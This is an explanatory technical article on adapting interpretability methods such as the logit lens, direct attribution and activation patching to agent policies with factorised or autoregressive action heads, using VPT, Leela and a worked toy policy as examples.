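# Applying language-model interpretability tools to policies that output a whole action at each timestep

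## Language models and one-pass policies: what differs at the output

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Most of their best-known tools come from work on language models, which read a text and produce one token (a word or a piece of one) per pass through the network. A game-playing agent or a robot controller instead often runs one pass per timestep (one cycle of observing, computing and acting), and that pass must determine the whole action, such as which way to move, where to aim and whether to fire. Researchers have already tried the language-model tools on Minecraft agents, chess networks and robots. The tools do transfer, but each depends on some feature of how a language model produces its output, and a given agent may lack that feature.

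### Policies, trunks and action heads

A policy is the network that maps what an agent observes, and what it remembers, to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. It usually has two parts. The trunk turns the observation into an internal vector, and the action head is the output layer, or set of layers, that turns the trunk's final vector into an action or its distribution. (An attention head is something else: a component inside a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, that moves information between positions in the input.)

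The simplest action head makes one categorical choice. It multiplies the final vector by a weight matrix with one row per option, which gives each option a score called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A chess network can work this way, with an output much like a language model's. The network in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), for example, scores 4,352 possible moves, where a language model would score its vocabulary.

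Other heads output several categorical choices at each timestep. MineDojo's *Action Space*, which documents a Minecraft research environment, lists eight choices per step, with 3, 3, 4, 25, 25, 8, 244 and 36 options. Scoring each option separately takes 348 logits, while scoring every combination would take about 1.58 billion. A factorised head scores the options separately, giving each action component (one part of the action, such as the movement direction) its own distribution, independent of the others once the trunk's output is fixed. An autoregressive head instead chooses the components in order, conditioning each choice on the earlier ones.

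For continuous actions such as steering angles and joint torques, the usual head outputs a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a spread for each dimension. Implementations differ in how they set the spread. In CraftJarvis' *Source code for minestudio.utils.vpt_lib.action_head*, part of a toolkit for Minecraft agents, a linear layer computes the means, while the spreads are learned constants that don't depend on the observation. In ObjectRL, a reinforcement-learning library, the network outputs both the mean and the logarithm of the spread, and a tanh function squashes the sampled value into the range from −1 to 1.

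A policy can also output discrete and continuous values together. The game agent in *TaskFrame* (2026) picks keys and mouse buttons one after another, up to four keys from 26 classes and up to two buttons from four. A flow-matching head produces the camera turn, in degrees, by starting from random noise and shifting it in learned steps. CraftJarvis handles multi-part actions more simply, with a dictionary of small heads that all read the same final vector. The heads' log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole action.

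### The action head of VPT

VPT is an agent from OpenAI that plays Minecraft from raw pixels with a keyboard and mouse, taking twenty actions a second. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained it to imitate about 70,000 hours of online video and then improved it with reinforcement learning. In the half-billion-parameter version, the trunk passes a frame of 128 by 128 pixels through a convolutional network, flattens the result into 131,072 numbers, and reduces those to a vector of 4,096. Four transformer blocks then update this vector using information from earlier frames. A version with about 250 million parameters has layers half as wide.

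The head took more thought to design because it had to cover 20 buttons, each on or off, and a mouse that moves along two axes. MineRL's *General Information*, which describes the underlying environment, represents the camera as two continuous numbers between −180 and 180. VPT divides each axis into 11 bins, narrow for small movements and wide for large ones. Scoring every combination of buttons and bins separately would mean more than 120 million options, and Baker and colleagues estimated that the final layer would need about 500 billion weights. Their early design instead treated every key as an independent choice.

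The final design lies in between. Forward and back exclude each other, so they give three options (forward, back or neither), as do left and right, and sprint and sneak. The nine item slots plus "none" give ten. Use, drop, attack and jump are each on or off, which gives sixteen combinations, and another switch records whether the camera moves. Opening the inventory excludes everything else and adds one option. The total is 3 × 3 × 3 × 10 × 16 × 2 + 1 = 8,641. The paper misprints this total as 8,461, but CraftJarvis' *General Information* gives 8,641 for this button head. A second head chooses among the 121 combinations of horizontal and vertical camera bins, and the agent ignores that choice when the camera switch is off.

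VPT makes two categorical choices from one vector. One distribution covers all the keys and whether to move the mouse at all, so it can represent the dependencies among them. A separate camera head chooses the direction of the mouse movement. It has no access to the keys the agent has just sampled, so it can't choose a direction to match them.

These differences don't come from Minecraft itself, since a newer agent for the game lacks them. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) builds on a vision-language model, assigns keys and mouse bins to spare tokens outside the ordinary vocabulary, and emits them one at a time, starting with the buttons, then the vertical camera value, then the horizontal one. Its output works like a language model's, so language-model tools need little change. They are harder to apply to VPT.

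### Three tools from language models

All three tools are easiest to understand in a transformer, which keeps a vector for each input token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. By the last layer, it equals the input embedding (the token's initial vector) plus everything the attention heads and other components have added.

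The logit lens applies the model's final output layer to an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, using a GPT-2 model with 48 layers, a vector of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The intermediate readings mostly made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses of roughly the right kind of word, and the model had often come close to its final answer well before the end. There were exceptions, such as a passage that required the model to repeat the word "plasma", where the word appeared only in the very last layers. The lens works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which encourages all the layers to use the same coordinates but doesn't guarantee that they will. As nostalgebraist points out, a network that rotated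 its vector at every layer could compute the same function and give meaningless readings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that the lens is correlational, because it shows what an analyst can recover from a vector, which later layers may not use. The tuned lens, a later variant, learns a correction for each layer to deal with the mismatch in coordinates, but it is still correlational.

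Direct attribution splits an output score into the parts that each internal component adds to it through the final linear layer. The final vector is a sum and the output layer is linear, so the logit is a sum too. If w is the row of output weights for some token, then

logit = w · (input embedding) + w · (output of component 1) + w · (output of component 2) + …

plus a constant if the layer has one. Transformers complicate this slightly, because they normalise the vector before the output layer. Barez and colleagues treat the normalisation, for a fixed input, as a rescaling that multiplies every part by the same factor, with the remainder folded into the neighbouring weights. Analysts often split the difference between two logits and not a single logit, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The word "direct" matters. The method counts what a component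 writes straight to the output and leaves out whatever it causes later components to write, so a component that the whole computation depends on can have a direct attribution of zero.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs. The model first runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the analyst stores its activations. It then runs on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's activation overwritten by the stored value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information that matters for the answer. One way to score the move is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that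 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. Zhang and Nanda prefer this to the probability of "Paris", which can miss components that make the right answer less likely. They also compared matched prompts with the older practice of adding random noise to the key words. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak of importance two to five times as high as matched prompts did, and in GPT-2 small it made one helpful attention head look harmful. They suspect that noise puts the network into states that never occur in normal use. Ablation, a related method, overwrites the activation with zero or an average instead.

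### What the tools take for granted

Between them, the three tools rely on a residual stream, one linear output layer over a vocabulary, token positions, a natural pair of prompts to compare, and a sampled token that is fed back as input.

Whether a policy has a residual stream depends on its architecture, not on whether it outputs actions. VPT's transformer blocks have one. The image network before them has residual connections but no equivalent stream, because the data change shape from stage to stage and the head's weights fit none of the earlier shapes. Many small control policies are plain stacks of layers in which each layer's output replaces the previous one. Without a running sum, there is no reason to expect sensible readings from the logit lens, and direct attribution can split only the last layer. Patching still works because it only needs an activation to overwrite.

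Policies usually keep a linear output layer, though it is often split into several parts. A categorical action head is a smaller version of a language model's output layer, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) adapts the logit lens to the move output of the chess network Leela. A Gaussian mean is also typically linear in the final vector, but it is a quantity in degrees or newton-metres and does not compete with other options for probability. A flow-matching head has no single linear map from the final vector to the action. Any nonlinear layer between the last residual sum and the head also prevents an exact split of the output into contributions from the terms in that sum, so an analyst should check the code for one before relying on the split.

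Losing the vocabulary matters more. GPT-2's tokens name many of the things a text can be about, so a reading from a middle layer can reveal a half-formed idea. An action head with only left, stay and right has no entry for a tree or an enemy, so a reading can show at most a lean towards one of the three. VPT has 8,641 button options, but they are awkward to interpret because each is a combination of keys. For example, "attack" is spread over 4,320 of them instead of having its own option.

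Language models have a separate vector for every token, so an analyst can ask where in the sentence some information is. Zhang and Nanda, for example, patch activations at the last token of the subject. In VPT's transformer each position is a frame, so an analyst can ask which moment in its memory the agent is drawing on. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives the length of that memory as 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play. To ask which object on the screen matters, the analyst has to go back into the image network, where the data still have a spatial layout. A recurrent policy keeps its hidden state in a single vector that it updates at each timestep, so there are no positions to choose from. Positions can also separate the parts of an action. In *JARVIS-VLA* the buttons and the two camera values come from different token positions, so an analyst can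 patch one without patching the others. This isn't possible in VPT, where they all come from the same vector at the same position.

The biggest practical difficulty with agents is constructing matched prompts. With a language model, an analyst can simply replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". Jucys and colleagues, who studied VPT, observe that it is hard to make a similarly small change in a changing game world, because the analyst has to recreate both the environment and the actions that led up to the moment. They managed it partly by building scenes by hand, such as a villager fenced in under a canopy of leaves. A policy with memory needs matched histories as well as matched frames. Matching is much easier for a chess network, whose input is a position that an analyst can edit square by square, and for robot policies that take a written instruction along with the camera image. *Do Vision-Language-Action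 Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies activation patching to robot policies of this kind, using clean and corrupted inputs that differ in a targeted way.

A language model's sampled token joins the input, where every later pass can use it. An analyst can therefore test a different choice by writing in a different token. A one-pass policy has no such loop within a timestep unless its head is autoregressive. Between timesteps, some policies receive their own last action as an input, but VPT receives only frames, so a key press affects its later inputs only by changing the picture. To test a different action in VPT, the analyst must also produce the frames that would have followed.

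Sampling also adds noise. Jucys and colleagues once gave VPT enough logs at the start of an episode to make a crafting table, and watched it pick them up in its inventory, drop them and go off to chop trees. They needed more than 500 episodes to see this happen again. Comparing action probabilities avoids some of this noise and is a finer measure than task success, which often shows only that the agent still functions. But this comparison can also miss effects. Ablating a single attention output in VPT changed its actions only where the agent was already uncertain.

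### A toy policy

A policy small enough to work out by hand is useful for checking what each tool measures. Let its final vector, h = (h1, h2), be the sum of an input embedding and the outputs of two components, A and B, added in that order.

| Step | Adds | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Component A | (2, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Component B | (−1, 2) | (1, 1) |

Two linear heads read the result. The move head has three options, with logits left = h1, stay = 0 and right = −h1. The fire head has two, with logits hold = 0 and fire = h1 + h2. The toy model leaves out normalisation and memory.

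With h = (1, 1), the move logits are 1, 0 and −1, and the softmax gives P(left) = 0.665, P(stay) = 0.245 and P(right) = 0.090. The fire logits are 0 and 2, which gives P(fire) = 0.881. Both heads depend on h1, and only the fire head depends on h2.

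## Independent action components and the choice of what to explain

In the toy policy, the move head and the fire head take the same vector as input, but neither receives the other's choice. The probability of moving left and firing is therefore the product of two probabilities, 0.665 × 0.881 = 0.586. Many agents that output several action components at once work this way. This design restricts where in the network the components can influence each other. It also gives an analyst several numbers to explain, instead of the usual one for a language model.

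### The factorised policy

Write s for everything the network has to go on at a timestep (its observation and its memory state) and a = (a_1, …, a_H) for an action with H components. A factorised policy then has the form

π(a|s) = π_1(a_1|s) × π_2(a_2|s) × … × π_H(a_H|s) = ∏ π_h(a_h|s),

where π_h is the distribution that head h outputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(a|s) = Σ log π_h(a_h|s).

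For left and fire in the toy policy, the joint log-probability is −0.408 − 0.127 = −0.535. For a categorical head, each term is the chosen option's logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the head's logits. For a Gaussian head, it is a log density. Gradients also add, so a gradient-based attribution of the joint log-probability is the sum of the attributions for the separate heads.

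Designers usually factorise a policy because the joint action space is large. In *Imitation Learning with Concurrent Actions in 3D Games*, Harmer, Gisslén and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to play a first-person shooter with 13 actions, which it could take in any combination. Their network outputs one probability per action rather than one per combination. It treats the actions as independent given the state, and so loses "all conditional dependencies". The agent still learned to run forward while strafing, turning and shooting. It scored about 100, against 47 for the human whose play it imitated and about 40 for an agent limited to one action at a time. Without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning alone, the multi-action agent scored only about 25, which Harmer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of working out which of several simultaneous actions earned a reward.

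### Two good pairs and a bad mixture

Suppose there are enemies on both sides, and two responses are equally good: move left and aim left, or move right and aim right. If each head gives left and right a probability of one half, all four pairs have a probability of one quarter, and the agent picks a mismatched pair half the time. Adjusting one head doesn't help. If p is the probability of moving left and q the probability of aiming left, the chance of a match is

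pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which equals one half whenever either p or q does. Both heads have to lean the same way, and strongly. With p = q, bringing mismatches below 1% takes a p of about 0.995, which means a gap of about 5.3 between the two logits in each head.

The problem is old. *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* illustrates it with a best policy that serves vodka and pickles 10% of the time and milk and cereal the other 90%. A policy that chose the drink and the food independently, in the same proportions, would serve a bad pairing 18% of the time. The same problem arises in language when a model outputs all the words of a sentence at once. In an example from *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017), if such a model allows both "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" as translations of "Thank you", it must also allow "Danke Dank".

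The limit applies only to mixtures of action pairs. A factorised head can represent a single pair, such as "always left and left", perfectly. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study a game in which two players score a point only if they choose different actions. If both players use the same policy, their average score can't exceed 0.5. Players with separate policies can reach 1 by settling on one of the two solutions, and which one they reach can depend heavily on how training started. Each head of a single network has its own output weights, so the heads resemble players with separate policies.

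The same caution applies to a figure in *Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026). If exactly two of five agents must act, and each acts independently with the same probability, they succeed at most 34.56% of the time. Five heads with their own weights could succeed every time if the same two always acted. But they can't choose at random which two act and still succeed every time while the trunk's vector stays the same.

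So if a factorised policy coordinates reliably while using both pairs, the trunk's final vector must already encode the choice of pair. More exactly, the covariance of two action components over many timesteps is the average covariance within a timestep, which comes from sampling, plus the covariance of the heads' expected outputs as the trunk's vector changes. In a factorised head, the sampling term is zero. Any coordination in the agent's play therefore comes from the trunk, and an analyst should look for it before the readout.

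Even so, the trunk may not contain a single variable for "the left plan". The move head and the aim head could read two different directions in the vector that agree only because both depend on where the enemy is. Distinguishing these cases requires an intervention. The argument also applies only between heads. In VPT, one head chooses all the keys, so only the pairing of keys with the camera direction has to come from the trunk.

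### Heads and inputs that carry earlier choices

An autoregressive head escapes the argument. Its policy is

π(a|s) = ∏ π_h(a_h | s, a_1, …, a_{h−1}),

so the movement can come out left or right with equal probability, and the aim can then copy it. The trunk's vector can stay undecided, because the weights that match the pair are in the head. Fu and colleagues show that a policy of this kind can cover every solution of their game. An analyst who read only the trunk of such an agent would find no commitment to either side, and might wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't coordinate.

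It is harder to say whether this matters in practice. *Efficient Entropy for Policy Gradient with Multidimensional Action Space* (Zhang, Vuong and colleagues, 2018) tested both designs on a task in which four agents each choose one of ten arms, and one assignment of agents to arms occasionally pays a large bonus. With the paper's recommended training method, an autoregressive policy chose that assignment in about 95% of the final rounds, and independent heads chose it in about 20%. But the best assignment is a single fixed action, which independent heads can represent. Their standard deviation across the ten training runs was about 40 percentage points, roughly what two successful runs and eight failures would give. The result suggests that independent heads made the best action harder to find, but it is weak evidence about what they can express.

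Rules from the environment can also link the components. Many games forbid some options at a given moment, often enforced by adding a large negative number to those options' logits. Bamford and Ovalle (2021), in *Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees*, describe masks that depend on the components already chosen. In a strategy game, for example, the chosen unit determines which commands are available. Such masks introduce dependence after the trunk, even if the network's heads are otherwise independent. Bamford and Ovalle also note that an earlier project on the game StarCraft II proposed an autoregressive policy but used an independent one, so it's worth checking the code before deciding which kind a policy is.

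An agent that receives its previous action as an input is a subtler case. On the first timestep, its heads may be evenly split, and it may pick a mismatched pair. On the next, the trunk receives "moved left" and can set both heads to left, so the mismatch lasts one step, or a fifteenth of a second at the rate Harmer and colleagues' agent acts. The argument still holds within each timestep, since the previous action reaches the heads through the trunk. But an analyst who traces back why the trunk set both heads to left will arrive at the previous action, and then at the random draw that produced it, rather than at anything in the scene that favoured left. In VPT, the visible result of the last action may influence the next one in the same way.

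Some agents rely on their previous action as an input. In *MAEA*, Jain, Tamarapalli and colleagues (2023) studied four agents trained on ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. Each agent receives a camera image, a written instruction and its previous action. To attribute the output to these inputs, they multiplied each feature at the layer where the three inputs meet by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature. Attribution was split fairly evenly among the inputs in two of the trained agents, while another, Episodic Transformer, relied mostly on the image. In two of the networks, the previous action received most of the attribution before any training, so a large share does not necessarily reflect anything the agent has learned.

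### How the designs compare in training

The broadest comparison comes from Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*. They tested six designs:

- a separate network for each component
- a shared trunk with independent heads
- a shared trunk with a value estimate for each head, combined by addition (VDN)
- a shared trunk with a value estimate for each head, combined by a learned mixing network (QPLEX)
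- a single head covering every combination
- an autoregressive policy

They crossed these with three learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and DQN), with discretised, continuous and mixed actions, and with four small environments. Dropping the impossible combinations left 220 configurations, and they trained each one with five random seeds. One environment, Hybrid-Shoot, has a mode close to the example above. The agent chooses a target and, separately, a place to shoot, and it scores a hit only if the two match.

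Autoregressive policies performed best overall, and shared trunks gave the best performance relative to the computation they required. With PPO, however, a shared trunk with per-head value estimates beat the autoregressive version. Flavin and Sen suspect that feeding sampled continuous values from one component into the next added more noise than signal. The single head over all combinations did worst, and most of the action spaces had between 300 and 6,000 combinations.

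The autoregressive design's lead may partly reflect its size, since it used a whole network for each component and so had more parameters than a shared trunk. Separate independent networks also did well, though they can't pass choices to each other, and Flavin and Sen attribute part of both designs' success to their size. The six designs didn't include a small autoregressive head on a shared trunk, which is the more natural alternative to the factorised head. Shared trunks came close with fewer parameters, which fits the idea that a trunk can usually handle the coordination itself.

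The VDN and QPLEX variants of PPO are still factorised policies for the purposes of analysis, because the combined value estimate shapes training but the agent chooses its action components independently when it plays. Gupta and colleagues prove a related result for teams of agents, that independent choices may be unable to produce the best joint action even when the value function identifies it. If the components have separate networks, there is no shared trunk in which to look for the pairing, and each network has to arrive at the same choice from the observation by itself.

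### One token for each action component

A decision transformer is a transformer trained on recorded play to predict the next action from a sequence of past observations, actions and target rewards. The usual version compresses a whole action into one token. In *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces*, Moodley, Thambi and colleagues (2024) gave each component of the action its own token and combined it with an embedding of the current image. They trained the model on two scenarios from ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. In one of them, Deadly Corridor, an action has four components (turning, moving forward or back, strafing and attacking), so each timestep takes six tokens and a context of 60 timesteps takes 360.

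The change improved performance, and it let Moodley and colleagues see individual components in the attention maps, which show how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. With one token for the whole action, the maps couldn't have separated attacking from moving. In one run, the agent fires at an enemy at timestep 21, and in at least two attention heads the attack tokens at timesteps 31 and 32 attend back to that moment. In the other scenario, a maze, several heads in layer 6 link the steps where the agent rounds a corner to a turn at step 12.

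This is weak evidence about how the agent makes decisions. The examples come from a few heads in sample runs, and Moodley and colleagues did not intervene on any of them. Attention weights show where a head reads from, but the information it reads may not affect the action. The attention from an action's tokens also comes too late to explain that action, because the model samples all the action's components from logits it computes from the state, before those tokens join the sequence. By the time the attack token at timestep 31 attends to timestep 21, the model has already chosen that attack, so the link can only affect later actions. Because the extra tokens join after sampling, they split up the record of past actions but leave the components of the next action independent of each other, so the action head is still not autoregressive.

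### Choosing the number to explain

Attribution needs a target, which is a single number, computed from the output, that the analysis tries to trace to its causes. A policy with several heads has many possible targets, and the attribution results for the same part of the network can differ depending on which one is chosen.

The logit of the chosen option is the simplest candidate, but it is ambiguous because a constant added to all of a head's logits cancels in the softmax. Adding 5 to the toy policy's move logits gives 6, 5 and 4, and P(left) is still 0.665. A part of the network that only added this constant would receive a large attribution for "left" without affecting the agent. The constant can also come from the weights. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (Tang and Agrawal, 2019) writes the logit of option j in action component i as w_ij · h + b_ij, where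 h is the trunk's final vector. Adding the same vector to every w_ij of one action component changes all its logits without changing its probabilities. Each head has its own arbitrary constant, so comparing logits across heads is meaningless. Agents trained with DQN are an exception because their outputs estimate future reward, so adding a constant to all the outputs changes the prediction even though the preferred action stays the same.

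Taking the difference between two logits in the same head removes the constant. The difference is also easy to interpret because it equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. In the toy policy, left minus right is 2, so left is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as right. Which options to compare depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Left minus right is useful for explaining the agent's direction, and left minus stay for explaining why it moves at all. For a linear head, the difference is linear in the final vector, so direct attribution can split it exactly. This is harder for VPT's button head, which has no single option for "attack". An analyst can add up the probabilities of all the options that include attack and take the log-odds against the rest, but that quantity is not linear in the final vector.

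The joint log-probability covers the whole action, and training methods such as PPO and imitation learning use it directly. When it is the target, however, effects on different heads can cancel, as in any sum over heads. Suppose an intervention changes the toy policy's final vector from (1, 1) to (2, −1). P(left) rises from 0.665 to 0.867, and P(fire) falls from 0.881 to 0.731. The table shows how three targets change (each figure is rounded separately).

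| Target | Move head | Fire head | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of left and fire | +0.265 | −0.186 | +0.078 |
| Divergence from the original distribution | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.227 |
| Change in entropy | −0.391 | +0.217 | −0.174 |

The intervention has made the agent more confident in its movement and less likely to shoot, but it barely changes the joint log-probability. An uncertain head can also dominate the sum. If VPT's camera head were spread evenly over its 121 options, it would contribute about −4.8, while a confident choice of keys would contribute almost nothing, so small shifts in the camera head could outweigh the contribution from the keys.

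Divergence avoids the cancellation. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_before / p_after) over the options, weighted by p_before. It is never negative, and for a factorised policy the joint divergence is exactly the sum of the heads' divergences, so one head's change can't offset another's. It also doesn't require the analyst to pick an option, which makes it useful for finding out which heads an intervention affects. However, it doesn't show the direction of a change, so a head that switches from left to right can score the same as one that switches from right to left. With autoregressive heads, comparing each component's overall distribution isn't enough. If movement and aim always match, an intervention could make them independent while leaving each at 50/50. Both separate divergences would then be zero, while the joint divergence would be log 2,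 or about 0.69.

Entropy measures how uncertain a head's output is, regardless of which option is most likely. It is useful for studying when an agent commits to an action and for finding uncertain timesteps, where ablations are more likely to change VPT's behaviour. For independent heads, the total entropy is the sum of the heads' entropies. For autoregressive heads, Zhang and colleagues show that adding the entropies along one sampled action gives the correct total on average, but not in every sample. Mixing discrete and continuous components is harder because the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on its units and can be negative. Measuring a camera turn in radians instead of degrees changes its entropy without changing the agent's behaviour. Flavin and Sen encountered a practical version of this problem in training, when a single entropy target for both kinds of component made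 one distribution collapse while the other spread out, so they used separate settings for each kind.

For a continuous component, an analyst can explain the value itself, such as the mean camera turn in degrees. Unlike a logit, this value has no arbitrary constant, since adding five degrees turns the camera further. Components are hard to compare because their ranges differ. In Platform, one of Flavin and Sen's environments, running speed goes from 0 to 30, hopping power from 0 to 720 and leaping power from 0 to 430. A contribution of 15 is half the range of running speed but about 2% of the range of hopping power. An analyst can divide each contribution by the component's allowed range, by the spread of the policy's own distribution, or by how much the value varies in normal play. Dividing by the policy's spread shows whether an effect stands out from the sampling noise. This measure is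 closely related to the divergence, because shifting a Gaussian's mean by d with a fixed spread σ produces a divergence of d²/(2σ²). Dividing by the variation in normal play shows whether the effect is large for this agent. The choice can change which component looks most affected, so a study should report it. The study should also check that the value was used, since Platform ignores hopping power when the agent runs, and VPT ignores its camera head when the camera switch is off.

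Averages are risky when the policy divides a continuous action into bins, because the learned distribution can have more than one peak. Tang and Agrawal trained policies on a one-step task with two separate peaks in the reward. With 11 bins, all five runs learned a distribution with two peaks. Four of the five Gaussian policies got stuck on a poor action, and the fifth found only one peak. If a binned head puts half its probability on hard left and half on hard right, its average is straight ahead, an action the agent never takes. The logit difference between the two bins would be a better target to explain.

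Jain and colleagues chose to attribute the probability of the action that the ALFRED agent itself predicts. They argue that attributing the training loss mixes up what the agent used with what it should have used to imitate the expert, while attributing the expert's action shows what would have led the agent to take that action instead. They thought using all the logits was reasonable, but not every architecture allows it. They also considered the interaction mask, the set of pixels an agent outputs to mark the object it wants to handle, but it favours vision and doesn't exist in every agent. They didn't test these arguments by comparing the attributions that the different targets produce. One drawback of their choice is that the gradient of a probability shrinks as the probability approaches 1. For two options, it is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p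 = 0.99. A confident decision can therefore receive almost no attribution, a problem that attributing a logit difference avoids.

One of their examples shows why a policy with several outputs needs several attribution targets. An agent correctly predicts that it should pick something up, but its mask covers a microwave, a mug and a tomato. The attribution for the action label is high on parts of the microwave and low on the tomato. This attribution helps explain the decision to pick something up, but the mistake is in the mask, which would need its own target.

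Separate targets still don't show which head matters for success. Flavin and Sen tested this with a small task where part of the observation determines which of two heads can earn the main reward. They estimated each head's importance as the difference between the value network's outputs for that head's best and worst options. This estimate had a correlation of about 0.97 with the head's true importance. A gradient-based estimate took less compute and worked just as well for training the agent, but it did not reliably identify which head was responsible.

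## Reading a discrete choice of action from intermediate layers

The action lens applies a policy's action head to an intermediate layer, to see which action the policy would choose if it stopped there. The analyst takes the residual stream after some layer, passes it through the final normalisation and the head, and applies the softmax:

P_ℓ = softmax(head(norm(r_ℓ))),

where r_ℓ is the running sum after layer ℓ. After the last layer, P_ℓ is the policy's real output. A factorised policy gives a separate reading for each head, so an analyst can follow movement and firing through the layers independently. An autoregressive head needs values for the earlier action components before it can score the later ones, and the natural choice is to supply the values the agent ended up choosing. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) does the equivalent for a language model's answers. It feeds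 in the final answer and records how probable each layer makes every token of it.

The lens works only if the intermediate vector is the same size as the final one, which in VPT limits the lens to the transformer blocks. The vector must also go through the same normalisation as the final vector, because the head's weights fit inputs of that scale. Finally, it must use roughly the same coordinates, so that the direction the head maps to "left" also represents "left" several layers earlier. An analyst can check the size and normalisation in the code. Mismatched coordinates are harder to notice because they produce a misleading probability rather than an error.

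Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that the lens and a simple trained classifier gave very different results on a small transformer that sorts sprays of particles from a collider into two classes. They scored each reading by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. After the last of the four ordinary layers, the lens had an AUC of 0.111, so its rankings were mostly backwards, while the classifier reached 0.977 on the same vectors. The information had been there since the first layer, and the block after these four layers, which pools the particles, turned it into the coordinates the head uses. From the lens alone, the network would have seemed to make its whole decision in the pooling block. The lens could mislead an analyst in the same way on any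 policy that pools its vectors just before the action head.

### The toy policy, layer by layer

Applying both heads after each step of the toy policy gives these readings:

| Read after | Vector | P(left) | P(fire) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | (0, −1) | 0.333 | 0.269 |
| Component A | (2, −1) | 0.867 | 0.731 |
| Component B | (1, 1) | 0.665 | 0.881 |

The embedding alone makes all moves equally likely and firing less likely than not. Component A makes both left and firing much more likely, and component B then makes left less likely and firing more likely still. The movement head's probability of left therefore rises above its final value before falling back, while the firing head's probability of firing rises at every step.

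Where a choice settles also depends on how settling is defined. If it means that the top option no longer changes, both heads settle after A. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman instead looks for the point where a move's logit passes 75% of its final value. By that rule, left settles after A, where its logit is already twice its final value, and fire settles only after B.

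Litman applied the rule to Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players and takes their rating as an input. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the logits of forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) crossed the threshold in later layers. Ablating the attention heads one at a time also showed the computation moving deeper, by half a layer to nearly a full layer. The lens result is more credible because an intervention agrees with it. A threshold on the difference between two logits would be safer, because a single logit includes an arbitrary constant.

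In any residual network that leaves the running sum unchanged between layers, a lens reading is the output the policy would give if every later component added nothing. In the toy policy, the reading after A is P(left) = 0.867, which is the probability the agent would act on if B's output were zero.

It can also miss a decision the network has already made. Suppose the vector had a third number that neither head uses. If A wrote its 2 there instead of in h1, and B then copied it into h1, P(left) would still be 0.333 after A, even though A had already determined the direction.

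### Leela's move head

The most thorough use of the action lens so far is on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine. The engine combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, but the network can choose a move by itself in a single pass. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied the network without the search. The network has 15 transformer layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, represented by a vector of 768 numbers. The input describes the current position and the seven before it.

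Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, describe the design of the move head, which scores pairs of squares. For each square, it computes one vector for the square as the start of a move (q) and another for the square as a destination (k). The score of moving from square i to square j is their dot product, divided by a constant:

logit(i → j) = q_i · k_j / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. This gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores, with some extra machinery for pawn promotions. The head then removes illegal moves and applies the softmax. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), an earlier description of the design, explains that masking illegal moves makes training more stable. For the lens, the mask has a side effect: every reading is a distribution over legal moves whatever the vector contains, so early readings look a little more sensible than they would otherwise.

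A language model predicts the next token from the vector at one position, so the logit lens needs only that vector. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that each move's score in Leela depends on the vectors at two squares. The softmax then compares moves from all over the board. Sandmann and colleagues therefore pass all 64 vectors from the same depth through the head together. The head multiplies two vectors and includes a small nonlinear layer, which would complicate direct attribution but not the lens, since the lens just runs the head as it is.

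### Adapting the lens to Leela's normalisation

Most recent transformers normalise the input to each attention or feed-forward sublayer and leave the running sum itself untouched. Leela's network uses an older arrangement, which normalises the running sum after every addition:

h ← norm(α · h + sublayer(h)), with α ≈ 2.34.

Each normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies every coordinate by its own learned scale. Each layer has two normalisations, so a vector taken after the tenth layer still has to pass through ten more before it reaches the head. Applying the head directly to that vector would give the head an input in the wrong scale, with some coordinates too large relative to others.

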